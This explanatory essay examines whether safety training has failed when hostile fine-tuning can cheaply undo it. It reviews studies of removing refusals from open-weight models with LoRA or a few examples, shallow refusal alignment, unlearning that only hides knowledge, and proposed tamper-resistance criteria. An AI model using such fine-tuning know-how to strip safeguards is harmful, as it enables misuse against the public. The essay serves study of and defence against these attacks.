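# Cheap invertibility as a failure criterion for safety training

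## Safety training, fine-tuning and what it takes to undo one with the other

Safety training is the part of a language model's development in which its makers try to stop it from helping with harmful requests, or from knowing how to. It usually comes after the model has learned most of what it knows. It works fairly well against ordinary users but badly against anyone who can train the model further. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that dozens of steps of hostile training were consistently enough to undo the leading methods (a step is one small update of the model on a handful of examples). When outsiders tested the most resistant methods, they lasted several hundred steps. A safeguard that can be undone with so little training may have failed, or it may have worked as intended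 for users with only the access its designers had in mind.

### Weights, activations and the two stages of training

A language model takes in text and generates more, one fragment at a time. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, arranged in grids called matrices. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations, which are the numbers the units output, change with the text being processed. Each layer produces thousands of activations at once, so researchers treat them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and speak of "directions" in that space.

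Training adjusts a model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It continues the training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, or rewards the model for some kinds of answer and penalises others. Most safety training is also fine-tuning.

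Anyone who fine-tunes a model benefits from its pretraining without having to repeat it, whether they are the developer adding a safeguard or an outsider removing it.

### Four ways to change what a model does

Refusal training is the most familiar kind of safety training. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. This changes how the model responds but doesn't try to remove the knowledge it would need to answer in full.

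Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. An engineer finds a direction in the activations associated with some behaviour, then adds or removes it. An example is the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Steering can leave the weights unchanged, and then anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the steering out.

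Representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal activations on harmful content move away from their original values. This is intended to interrupt the process that leads to a harmful answer, whatever prompt started it.

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a model that neither exhibits nor retains the knowledge or behaviour in a given set of examples, and that does as well as before on everything unrelated. A model that never shows a piece of knowledge but still holds it somewhere in its weights has not met that goal, and a short fine-tune is one way to test whether the knowledge remains. One well-known unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), drives the activations on the targeted content towards a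 fixed random vector.

### The weight difference and its rank

When an intervention changes a model's weights, the weight difference, ΔW, is the new weights minus the old ones, calculated for each matrix. A toy example with a two-by-two matrix shows what researchers look for in ΔW.

```
before        after         ΔW
1   0         3   4         2   4
0   1         1   3         1   2
```

A weight matrix multiplies activations, so this ΔW turns a pair of activations (x, y) into (2x + 4y, x + 2y), which is the number x + 2y times the pair (2, 1). Although all four entries changed, the effect of the change depends on a single quantity from the input, x + 2y, and always lies along a single direction in the output, (2, 1). This ΔW therefore has rank 1, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output.

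Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its directions. Here, an input of length 1 along (1, 2) comes out with length 5, and an input along (2, −1), at right angles to it, comes out as zero, so the singular values are 5 and 0. Real weight differences rarely have singular values of exactly zero, because training tends to change the weights at least slightly in every direction. Researchers therefore often report the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. If the second singular value were 1 instead of 0, the rank would rise from 1 to 2, but the stable rank would rise only from 1 to 1.04.

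### LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) suspected that the useful part of such a change has low rank, and designed a method that allows only low-rank changes. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is used as the change ΔW. If W₀ is 4096 × 4096 and the chosen rank is 16, then B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096, so each has 65,536 entries. LoRA therefore trains 131,072 entries, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

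Hu and colleagues found that a surprisingly low rank was enough to adapt GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to turn English questions into database queries. When they adapted two of the matrices in each layer, accuracy was 73.4% with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. They did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining data.

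The share of weights trained, here 0.8%, is a poor guide to how much computation fine-tuning takes. LoRA mainly saves memory and storage. For GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that records the change from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training ran only about a quarter faster, because each step still has to pass the text through the entire model. The memory savings matter a good deal for safeguards, because they let people with modest hardware fine-tune models. Undoing safety training with LoRA also doesn't show that the safety training was itself a low-rank change, because LoRA limits only the rank of the change it makes.

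### Who might do the reversing

How much effort it takes to undo an intervention may depend on who is undoing it, because people differ widely in what they can do to a model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it on whatever they like, edit its activations and delete any content filter that came with it. The developer cannot monitor these changes or recall the copy. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

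A customer of a fine-tuning service sends training data to a company, which runs the training on its own machines and lets the customer use the resulting model. The company can screen the data, test the altered model, repair it or close the account. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive such changes, that defences which act during or after fine-tuning require this kind of central control. These defences are no use once the weights are public. Screening can also fail, since researchers have got harmful training past it with data written to look innocent.

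These two people are becoming harder to tell apart. The AI company Thinking Machines runs a service, Tinker, that fine-tunes open-weight models for customers, using LoRA so that many customers can share the same machines. In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the full weights were on Hugging Face and that the model could also be fine-tuned on Tinker. Even careful screening by a service can do little about a person who could download the same model. OpenAI seems to be leaving the fine-tuning business. A customer's post on its forum, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email that gives existing customers until 6 January 2027 to start new training jobs.

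Some people weaken a safeguard without meaning to. An early paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), drew attention to both routes, open weights (Meta's Llama models) and a fine-tuning service (OpenAI's for GPT-3.5 Turbo). It reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also eroded safety, though less than hostile data did. The problem persists, and Hossain and colleagues treat accidental tampering as a threat in its own right and include harmless fine-tuning among the nine kinds of tampering they test.

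A developer can sometimes reverse training by restoring an earlier copy of the model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which required no training, only a stored copy of the earlier weights and control over which version the public could use. Developers can also test their own models by attacking them. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss through hostile fine-tuning before releasing it, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported such a test before release.

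### The cost to invert

The difficulty of inverting an intervention is the least data, training or computation needed to restore the behaviour it removed. The field has no settled name for this, and researchers variously call it durability, resistance or recovery cost. In work on unlearning, the usual term is relearning. Barez and colleagues list "robustness to relearning" among the properties to check in an unlearned model, and note that early work on image models used relearning time to gauge how deep the unlearning had gone.

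There is also no settled unit for measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to undo safety training. Casper and colleagues mention tokens (the fragments of text a model trains on), steps, compute and effort, and the choice can affect how impressive a result seems. They observe that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only a few minutes and tens of dollars, unless the training data is hard to get, even though resistance to that many steps sounds formidable.

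The word "least" in the definition covers every method anyone could use, but an experiment tries only some of them. A successful attack therefore shows that undoing the training takes no more resources than the attacker used. An unsuccessful one shows much less, because a better choice of data or settings might have worked. "Restores" also needs a precise meaning, because Hossain and colleagues found that some kinds of tampering leave a model that complies with everything but is too damaged to be of practical help. They therefore count an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test falls by no more than a tenth.

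How high could the cost go? With enough fine-tuning on enough data, Casper and colleagues write, someone can undo the safeguards of any model, so it is always finite. A natural ceiling is the cost of doing without the model altogether. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, built their definitions around that ceiling, and these are the nearest thing to a formal account of the cost to invert. They imagine an adversary who adapts a released model to a harmful task and picks the best procedure from a given range. Two quantities then capture how much the released model helps:

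- Data: fix the number of examples, n. Take the best score the adversary can reach from the released model, and subtract the best score from a copy with random weights, trained on the same n examples.
- Compute: fix a score, p. Take the computation needed to reach p from random weights, and subtract the computation needed to reach it from the released model.

If both are zero or below, the adversary may as well start from scratch, and the block is as effective as it can be. (The paper's experiments dealt only with data.) This is a reasonable target for a small model but a very distant one for a large model. If a safeguard raises the cost of reversal from $20 to $20,000 on a model that cost $100 million to train, that thousandfold increase might well deter a casual misuser, but the adversary still saves more than 99.9% of the cost of a new model. Whether to call that a success depends on whether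 one compares the new cost of reversal with the old one or with the cost of training a model from scratch.

Strictly speaking, inverting a change means recovering exactly what was there before. LoRA allows this, since subtracting BA from the altered matrix gives W₀, but it requires a copy of BA or of the old weights, which usually only the developer has. An attacker can restore the old output on harmful requests without either. Suppose that harmful requests always produce the activations (1, 0) in the toy example. The safety change ΔW then adds (2, 1) to the output, and the attacker can cancel this by adding a matrix with rows (−2, 0) and (−1, 0). What remains of the safety change has rows (0, 4) and (0, 2), which is not zero but has no effect on the harmful requests. Many other matrices would also work.

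It is also possible to get the old weights back without getting the old behaviour back. The Llama 3 and Qwen3 families include base models alongside the versions with further training, so anyone can download weights that never went through that training. But a base model is a raw text predictor, and a would-be misuser probably wants an assistant that does what it is asked. The cost to invert refers to recovering the behaviour, not the weights.

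### What is in dispute

Almost no one in this literature doubts that fine-tuning can undo safety training. Researchers disagree about whether a safeguard has failed if it stops everyone who can only write prompts but someone with the weights can remove it in minutes, or whether that is a failure only for models with public weights. They also disagree about whether developers should want every change to be hard to reverse, since some changes turn out to be mistakes.

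Experiments could settle other disagreements, such as why a small fine-tune can undo safety training. One popular explanation is that safety training changes the model along only a few directions, so the change is easy to cancel. That could be false, or it could be true but not the reason. Reversal may be easy simply because the model never lost the underlying ability, in which case spreading the change over more directions would make reversal only slightly harder. The practical question is whether a developer can make reversal hard in a model that has already learned something dangerous, or has to keep the dangerous material out of pretraining.

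## The case that a safety intervention fails if it is cheap to reverse

This view grew out of a worry that model weights would escape their developers' control. Licences, vetting and paid access protect a model by restricting who can use it, and Henderson and colleagues doubted that these restrictions would hold. Meta had offered its Llama model only to applicants it approved, but the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter for offensive pictures, which anyone could disable by deleting a few lines of code. If the weights of powerful models will eventually get out, the last line of defence has to be in the weights themselves.

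Ordinary safety training also changes a model's weights, and Henderson and colleagues considered it an essential part of a safe release. But it aims only to make the model harmless as released. They proposed adding task blocking, which trains the model to be harder to adapt to harmful tasks while keeping it good at the tasks its developer wants. The aim is to bring the effort of harmful adaptation closer to that of training from random weights.

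In each round, their method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well and the permitted task would still go well. They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the harmful one was to identify the person's gender. They first had to replace the pronouns with "they" and "their", because a model with random weights could otherwise learn the harmful task from ten examples, which left little to block. Simulated attackers then tried 50 combinations of settings. They did about as badly starting from the blocked model as from random weights, however much data they had. An older technique, which removes gender information from the activations without simulating an attack, made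 no apparent difference once the attackers had fine-tuned the model.

Results from one tiny model and one pair of tasks can't show that task blocking would work on a chatbot. The older technique's failure matters more here because it was an early sign that cleaning up a model's activations doesn't make the model hard to retrain.

### The price in 2023 and since

Within a year, researchers were measuring what it cost to reverse real safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what had been the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used a single GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) and spent less than $200 on renting it and making the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). Its scores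 on two general tests each rose by a point, so the fine-tuning hadn't damaged it. It also answered most of 103 further requests involving copyright, which the training examples hadn't covered.

Meta had described its safety training in detail but had not discussed what outsiders might do by fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues concluded that once weights are public, safety training "does not effectively prevent model misuse", and they urged developers to test for this before any release. They knew of no technique that provably removed unsafe abilities without compromising the model, so they suggested a smaller goal, a guarantee against LoRA up to a certain rank. Their evidence is limited because they counted refusals and did not grade how much the answers would have helped a criminal. They accepted that the models of the day could do only limited harm, but they were concerned about future models,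 which they expected to be much more dangerous.

The price of removing safeguards has stayed low, and hardly anyone disputes it. In the 2023 paper that tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to get past the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) repeats that figure while arguing against restricting open weights. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt had weakened the safeguards of 15 language models, including in categories of harm unrelated to the prompt. Outside the laboratory, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

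### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, made the aim set by Henderson and colleagues a condition of safety. However safe a model is in ordinary use, they wrote, "if its safety guards can easily be removed the model is fundamentally unsafe." Others have since made the same demand in milder terms. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which describes software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards, says responsible developers have a duty to keep their models safe under "foreseeable accidents and adversarial pressure". According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), a safeguard is robust once the weights are public only if it can survive hostile fine-tuning.

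The verdict turns on the word "easily", and Rosati and colleagues offered a way to make it precise. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, such as the score that a toxicity classifier gives to the model's answers, and the highest acceptable value, φ. Write M(t) for the protected model after an attacker has fine-tuned it for t steps. The first condition, resistance, then comes in two strengths:

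- Strong resistance: f(M(t)) ≤ φ for every t, however large.
- Weak resistance: f(M(t)) ≤ φ for every t up to some limit T, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget.

T is the number of training steps needed to reverse the safety training. They recommend setting φ to the safety-trained model's harmfulness before any attack. Under a looser standard, the attacked model would only have to be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, but they don't count that as a real defence.

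Strong resistance would mean that no amount of effort could reverse the safeguard, which Casper and colleagues rule out. In practice, the criterion therefore requires weak resistance with a large T, and whether a safeguard has failed depends on the resources the defender assumes an attacker has.

The other conditions rule out useless defenses. Stability means the protected model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks, so a defender can't protect a model by wrecking it. Generalization means the protection holds against harmful examples the defender never had. In the hardest case, the attacker trains on a different kind of example, such as answers to dangerous questions when the defender prepared for toxic text. Trainability means people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes about as quickly as before. Rosati and colleagues made this condition optional, since a model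 that nobody could fine-tune would be safe from this attack. They included it because many well-meaning people would otherwise want to undo the protection.

### Refusals that reach only the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training is easy to reverse largely because of a shortcut in refusal training. Qi and colleagues studied safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with seven billion weights, which began more than 96% of their answers to harmful requests with the same few phrases, such as "I cannot". They then supplied those openings to the base models, which had never had safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests without a supplied opening, but only 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Because each token depends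 on those before it, an answer that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, so a model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin its answers with a refusal.

Safety training seems to have changed little beyond the models' first few tokens. Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version along the same harmful answers, token by token. Their predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and were similar after that. A model trained this way can still look safe, because the probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. In the extreme case, training pushes the first probability to 0 and leaves the second at 1, and the product is still 0.

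The usual training doesn't correct this. People who write example answers don't include ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When a developer trains by reward, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuation that would earn it a penalty.

An attacker who fine-tunes the model then has very little to overwrite. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. Its predictions for the opening tokens changed most. If φ is set at 5%, the limit T for this model was at most one step.

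Qi and colleagues tried to deepen safety training by using examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This worked well against people who can interfere only with the opening of an answer. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The safety training also held up slightly better under harmless fine-tuning, but hostile fine-tuning still broke it, which suggests that shallowness is not the only reason safety training is easy to reverse.

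In another experiment, the researchers changed the fine-tuning procedure to keep the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones. After training on the harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the opening tokens does seem to be an attacker's quickest way to undo safety training. But this protection works only where a company runs the fine-tuning and can require this procedure, and the failure of the deeper training suggests that an attacker who can't use this method has others that take little more effort.

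### Hidden or removed

A more basic explanation is that the model never lost the knowledge it declines to use. Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023) argues that fine-tuning rewards or penalises only a model's outward behaviour, so it doesn't strongly tend to erase anything inside. Instead, the model learns something more like "a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms". Jain and colleagues (2023) also described a wrapper, and wrote that further fine-tuning on a relevant task brings about a "sample-efficient 'revival' of the capability". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage at its opening.

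Casper's remedy was deep forgetting, the idea that a model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its job requires. This would guard against more than hostile fine-tuning. Developers cannot foresee every way a model might go wrong, including new jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training), planted backdoors and deception by the model itself, but a capability the model lacks can't surface in any of them. Casper's post lists eight properties that a well-scoped model should have, and one is that it stays incapable after fine-tuning on small amounts of data. Even this demanding standard allows for a model that could relearn the material from more data.

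Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave "removed" an exact meaning. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, where someone trains the same model on that world's text and then applies the same unlearning method to the date. If the method really removes the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

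I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Refusal training isn't meant to be hard to reverse. Deeb and Roger argue that most unlearning is also easy to reverse, which makes it more like refusal training than its name implies. When they trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, the models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on other such facts learned in pretraining.

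Hiding information in a model is known to protect it only against attacks that people have already tried. RMU, for example, withstood many automated jailbreaks but failed against ones that people wrote by hand. If the information has been removed, an attacker can restore it only by supplying it. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't require removal, because making the information hard enough to reach would work just as well. They prefer the stricter standard because researchers have tended to overestimate how hard hidden information is to reach.

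### Does cheap reversal show that the knowledge was only hidden?

People who hold this view often infer that if an intervention was easy to reverse, it only hid what it was meant to remove. This inference is logically equivalent to the claim that real removal would make recovery hard. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found it false. Rosati also led the work on immunization, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the view.

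Their simplest counterexample is a model with one adjustable weight, a. The input X is either +1 or −1, the model outputs a times X, and the task is to output X. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer, so by this measure removal is complete. The training error is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and from then on the model is always right. That step taught the model the task rather than uncovering a hidden answer, and one step was enough because the input already contained everything the task needed.

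They found something similar in a real but very small language model, BERT-Tiny. They taught it a task, used an unlearning method to scrub the task out, and counted the fine-tuning steps needed to bring it back. The scrubbed models took 252 steps on average, while models that had never learned the task took only 75. Going by step count alone, one would conclude that the scrubbed models retained less of the task than models that had never learned it. The comparison is a little uneven, because the untaught models were worse at the other task that the scrubbing was meant to preserve. In a further run, the researchers rescaled some of a scrubbed model's weights without changing any of its outputs or the information it contained, and recovery fell from 280 steps to 25.

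If a little training restores a capability, that only counts as evidence that the intervention hid the capability if a model that never had it would need much more of the same training to acquire it. Deeb and Roger complained in 2024 that relearning tests lacked a reliable baseline, without which nobody can tell whether a given number of training steps is many or few.

When training on ten examples undoes refusal training, the model must already have had the ability to answer, because ten examples can't teach it to answer hundreds of requests on different subjects. With unlearning, the content of the attacker's data is better evidence that the knowledge remained than its quantity is, because unrelated text can't reteach the missing material. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method and found that training on unrelated data almost completely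 restored the original performance.

Deeb and Roger's test on other facts relies on the same reasoning, and for one of their datasets, a list of randomly invented birthdays, they checked whether learning some of the facts helps a model guess the others. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on some of them. It got at most 31.2% of the rest right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So "hidden" is a fair description for the unlearning methods in these two studies, but the small number of training steps does not establish this.

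The next step, from "hidden" to "failed", assumes that the developer meant the safeguard to hold against people who can train the model. Critics deny this for models whose weights stay private. Proponents can reply that private weights may leak and that companies sell fine-tuning on closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

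A version of the argument closer to Henderson and colleagues' original does not require the model to be hiding knowledge. An attacker who gets a dangerous assistant for $200 has no reason to care whether the money uncovered old knowledge or taught new knowledge. The resistance condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore covers both cases. By that standard, a model that learns a harmful task from scratch in 75 steps also fails. The 2026 result doesn't undermine this argument, but it makes the standard harder to meet, because a developer who really did remove the knowledge might still have a model that is cheap to misuse.

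An attacker can recover hidden knowledge by training the model on unrelated or partial material, but has to supply absent knowledge in their own data. Someone who turns to a model for help with a pathogen because they lack the expertise may have no such data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. Counting the dollars or training steps needed to reverse a safeguard leaves this obstacle out, so two safeguards with the same count could offer very different protection against someone without that expertise.

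## The case that cheap reversal is intended, unavoidable or useful

Critics have questioned three assumptions behind calling a safeguard a failure because it is easy to remove: that its makers meant it to last, that they could have made it last, and that a model that is hard to change would be a good thing to have.

### What Meta was trying to do

In 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture published *unRLHF*, a blog post by Pranav Gade, who had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. It presents this as a "failure mode of releasing model weights", because anyone could alter the model after Meta had tested it. The LoRA study by Lermen and colleagues came from the same line of work.

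One reader thought the framing was unfair. The reader argued that Meta wanted to give ordinary users a chatbot that behaved well from the start, and to let technical users change it however they liked. If asked, Meta's researchers would have said they weren't trying to stop people from modifying the model in harmful ways. On this view, Gade had shown that the training failed against an attack it was never built to resist. The reader added that anyone who thinks Meta should have resisted that attack ought to argue for that directly.

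Gade replied that safety did seem to be one of Meta's main concerns, since the company had held back the 34-billion-weight version of Llama 2 because it fell short of Meta's safety standards. The reader agreed that Meta cared about safety, but only about how the chatbot behaved as delivered. This would explain why Meta also released the base models, which had no safeguards, and never tested whether fine-tuning would remove the chat models' safeguards. Gade accepted the distinction and said he wanted people without a technical background to see it. He had expected the attack to work but hadn't known how much it would cost, and he thought developers should know the cost when they decide what to release.

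The reader seems to be right about Llama 2. If the refusal training was meant to provide a pleasant default, it succeeded, and the $200 cost of reversing it is not evidence that it failed. But this doesn't justify releasing the weights. A company that publishes weights has to consider everyone who will download them, including people its safety training was never meant to stop. A developer who cites refusal training as a reason why publishing the weights is safe also can't use this defence.

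As long as anyone can download the base models, no safeguard on the chat version can make misuse harder than turning a base model into an assistant. Gade still preferred to start from the chat version, and in a handful of conversations he found his altered chat model more helpful than an unrestricted model that someone had trained from the base. But there is some evidence that making a good assistant out of a base model takes very little effort.

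### How much information it takes to redirect a model

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and later training mostly brings that knowledge out. If this is true, the fact that a little fine-tuning can reverse safety training may not be the fault of any particular safety method. A short fine-tune taught the model which parts of its knowledge to use, so another can teach it to use different parts.

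The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Supporters pointed to a 2023 result in which 1,000 examples made a base model good at following instructions. Critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more data than that. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to clarify the dispute by measuring adaptation in bits.

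They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring the answers. A program solves the task at level δ if its average score is at least δ. Task complexity then comes in two versions:

- C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that solves T at level δ.
- C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights, θ, which don't count towards its length.

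Suppose the task is to solve school maths problems with 90% accuracy. The program's length, C(T_δ), is presumably enormous, because the program has to contain everything it needs to understand English and plan a calculation. If it can use a good model's weights, it may need little more than a command to load the model and a hint about how to answer. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that C(T_δ | θ), the program's length given the weights, is small for many difficult tasks.

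No general procedure can find the shortest program, so nobody can compute these quantities exactly. But any program that works gives an upper bound. If a 500-byte program reaches the target score, the complexity is at most 500 bytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways:

- The program contains a compressed prompt, which it puts in front of each question.
- It contains compressed training examples, and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
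- It contains the trained weights of a small add-on to the model, such as a LoRA.

They compressed the text with the model itself, which saves space because the model can predict much of what comes next. The count included the script and its data, but not standard software libraries. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and add-on weights among the longest.

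The three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems without help. One program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. The script alone accounts for at least 2,832 of those bits, so the part specific to maths takes up less than 200 bytes.

Reaching a base model's best score took a much larger program. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, stopped improving at maths only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. Olmo3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for maths and 3 megabytes for following instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on versions of both models that had been through post-training, which covers all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. For these versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes,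 hardly improved the scores. The researchers summarise this as a collapse from megabytes or gigabytes to less than a kilobyte. Part of the drop may have occurred because the post-training of both models included practice material for these two tests. The researchers ran two further tasks to separate the effects.

### What short programs imply for safeguards

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test safety behaviour. They suggest only that someone could use their measure to assess an open-weight release, on the grounds that publishing a model's weights doesn't make a harmful task easier if the model contains little information about that task.

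Applying the result to safeguards requires a further argument. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, and the rest of post-training has made the model good at following requests, so answering harmful ones is probably a task with a short program. The attacks that used ten examples are consistent with this, because a program containing ten examples is short. But like a successful attack, a working program puts only an upper bound on how hard a safeguard is to remove, so the method can't show that a safeguard is hard to remove.

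To show that cheap reversal is unavoidable, one would have to prove that C(T_δ | θ) is small for every useful model, whatever its developer did to prevent it. No such theorem exists in this framework. The general limit that Vergara-Browne and colleagues do prove is

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ)

which holds because a program can always ignore the weights. This leaves room for a model that is excellent at most things and no help at all with one harmful task, which is the ideal that Henderson and colleagues set. The experiments don't count against that ideal either. They measured training that was meant to make useful tasks easier, and no training that was meant to make a harmful task harder.

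Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only a program's final length, not the work of producing it, so an attacker might need a great deal of computation to find even a short program that removes a safeguard. Their result does support the more modest claim that if a developer trains a capable, obedient assistant and then adds refusals in the ordinary way, no one should be surprised when a small change removes them.

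### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that an aligned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining when someone fine-tunes it further.

Their argument treats a model as a device for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Suppose a model of limited size has to compress a very large pretraining dataset, D₁, and a small alignment dataset, D₂. Someone then adds a little new data, and the model has to fit the old datasets less well to make room for it. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset:

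|D₁| × (loss of fit to D₁) ≈ |D₂| × (loss of fit to D₂)

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the softer one stretches further. SmolLM3's developers, for example, initially pretrained it on 8 trillion tokens and used 37.5 billion distinct tokens in post-training, a ratio of about 213 to 1. If the formula held exactly, a small disturbance would do about 200 times as much damage to what the model learned in post-training as to what it learned in pretraining.

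The theorem is unlikely to hold exactly. Its proof assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape and that the model compresses all the datasets at once. In practice, the model trains on the new data last and no longer sees the rest. The theorem is better taken as a reason to expect a lopsided effect than as an estimate of its size.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than those with less. The decline then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the models were nearly back to their pretrained behaviour. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

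This result fits poorly with the spring analogy. A larger set of safe answers should act as a stiffer spring and give way less, but the models trained on more safe answers gave way more. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that the extra training had taken the models further from where they began, so the pull back was stronger. That may be right, but it differs from the explanation based on dataset size.

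More recent work on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B supports part of this account. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that safety scores fell rapidly to their starting level under hostile fine-tuning, however long the safety training had lasted. They also trained models to misbehave and then fine-tuned them on harmless answers, which removed most of the bad behaviour in a few steps. So models are pulled back towards their earlier behaviour, whether that was better or worse.

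Huang and colleagues also offer a reason why some models return faster than others. In the simplest version of their theory, which considers the choice of a single token, the pull on an aligned model is

−p × (a₁² + a₂² + …) + (1 − p) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

Here p is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. The a's are the probabilities of each possible token when the answer turns out to be aligned, and the b's are the probabilities when it doesn't. A negative total means a pull away from alignment. Squaring makes the total depend on how concentrated the probabilities are. The squares add up to 1 if the model always chooses the same token, and to 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

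If a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, always with the same first word, and its harmful answers start in ten equally likely ways, the pull is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If its refusals also start in ten equally likely ways, the pull is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08.

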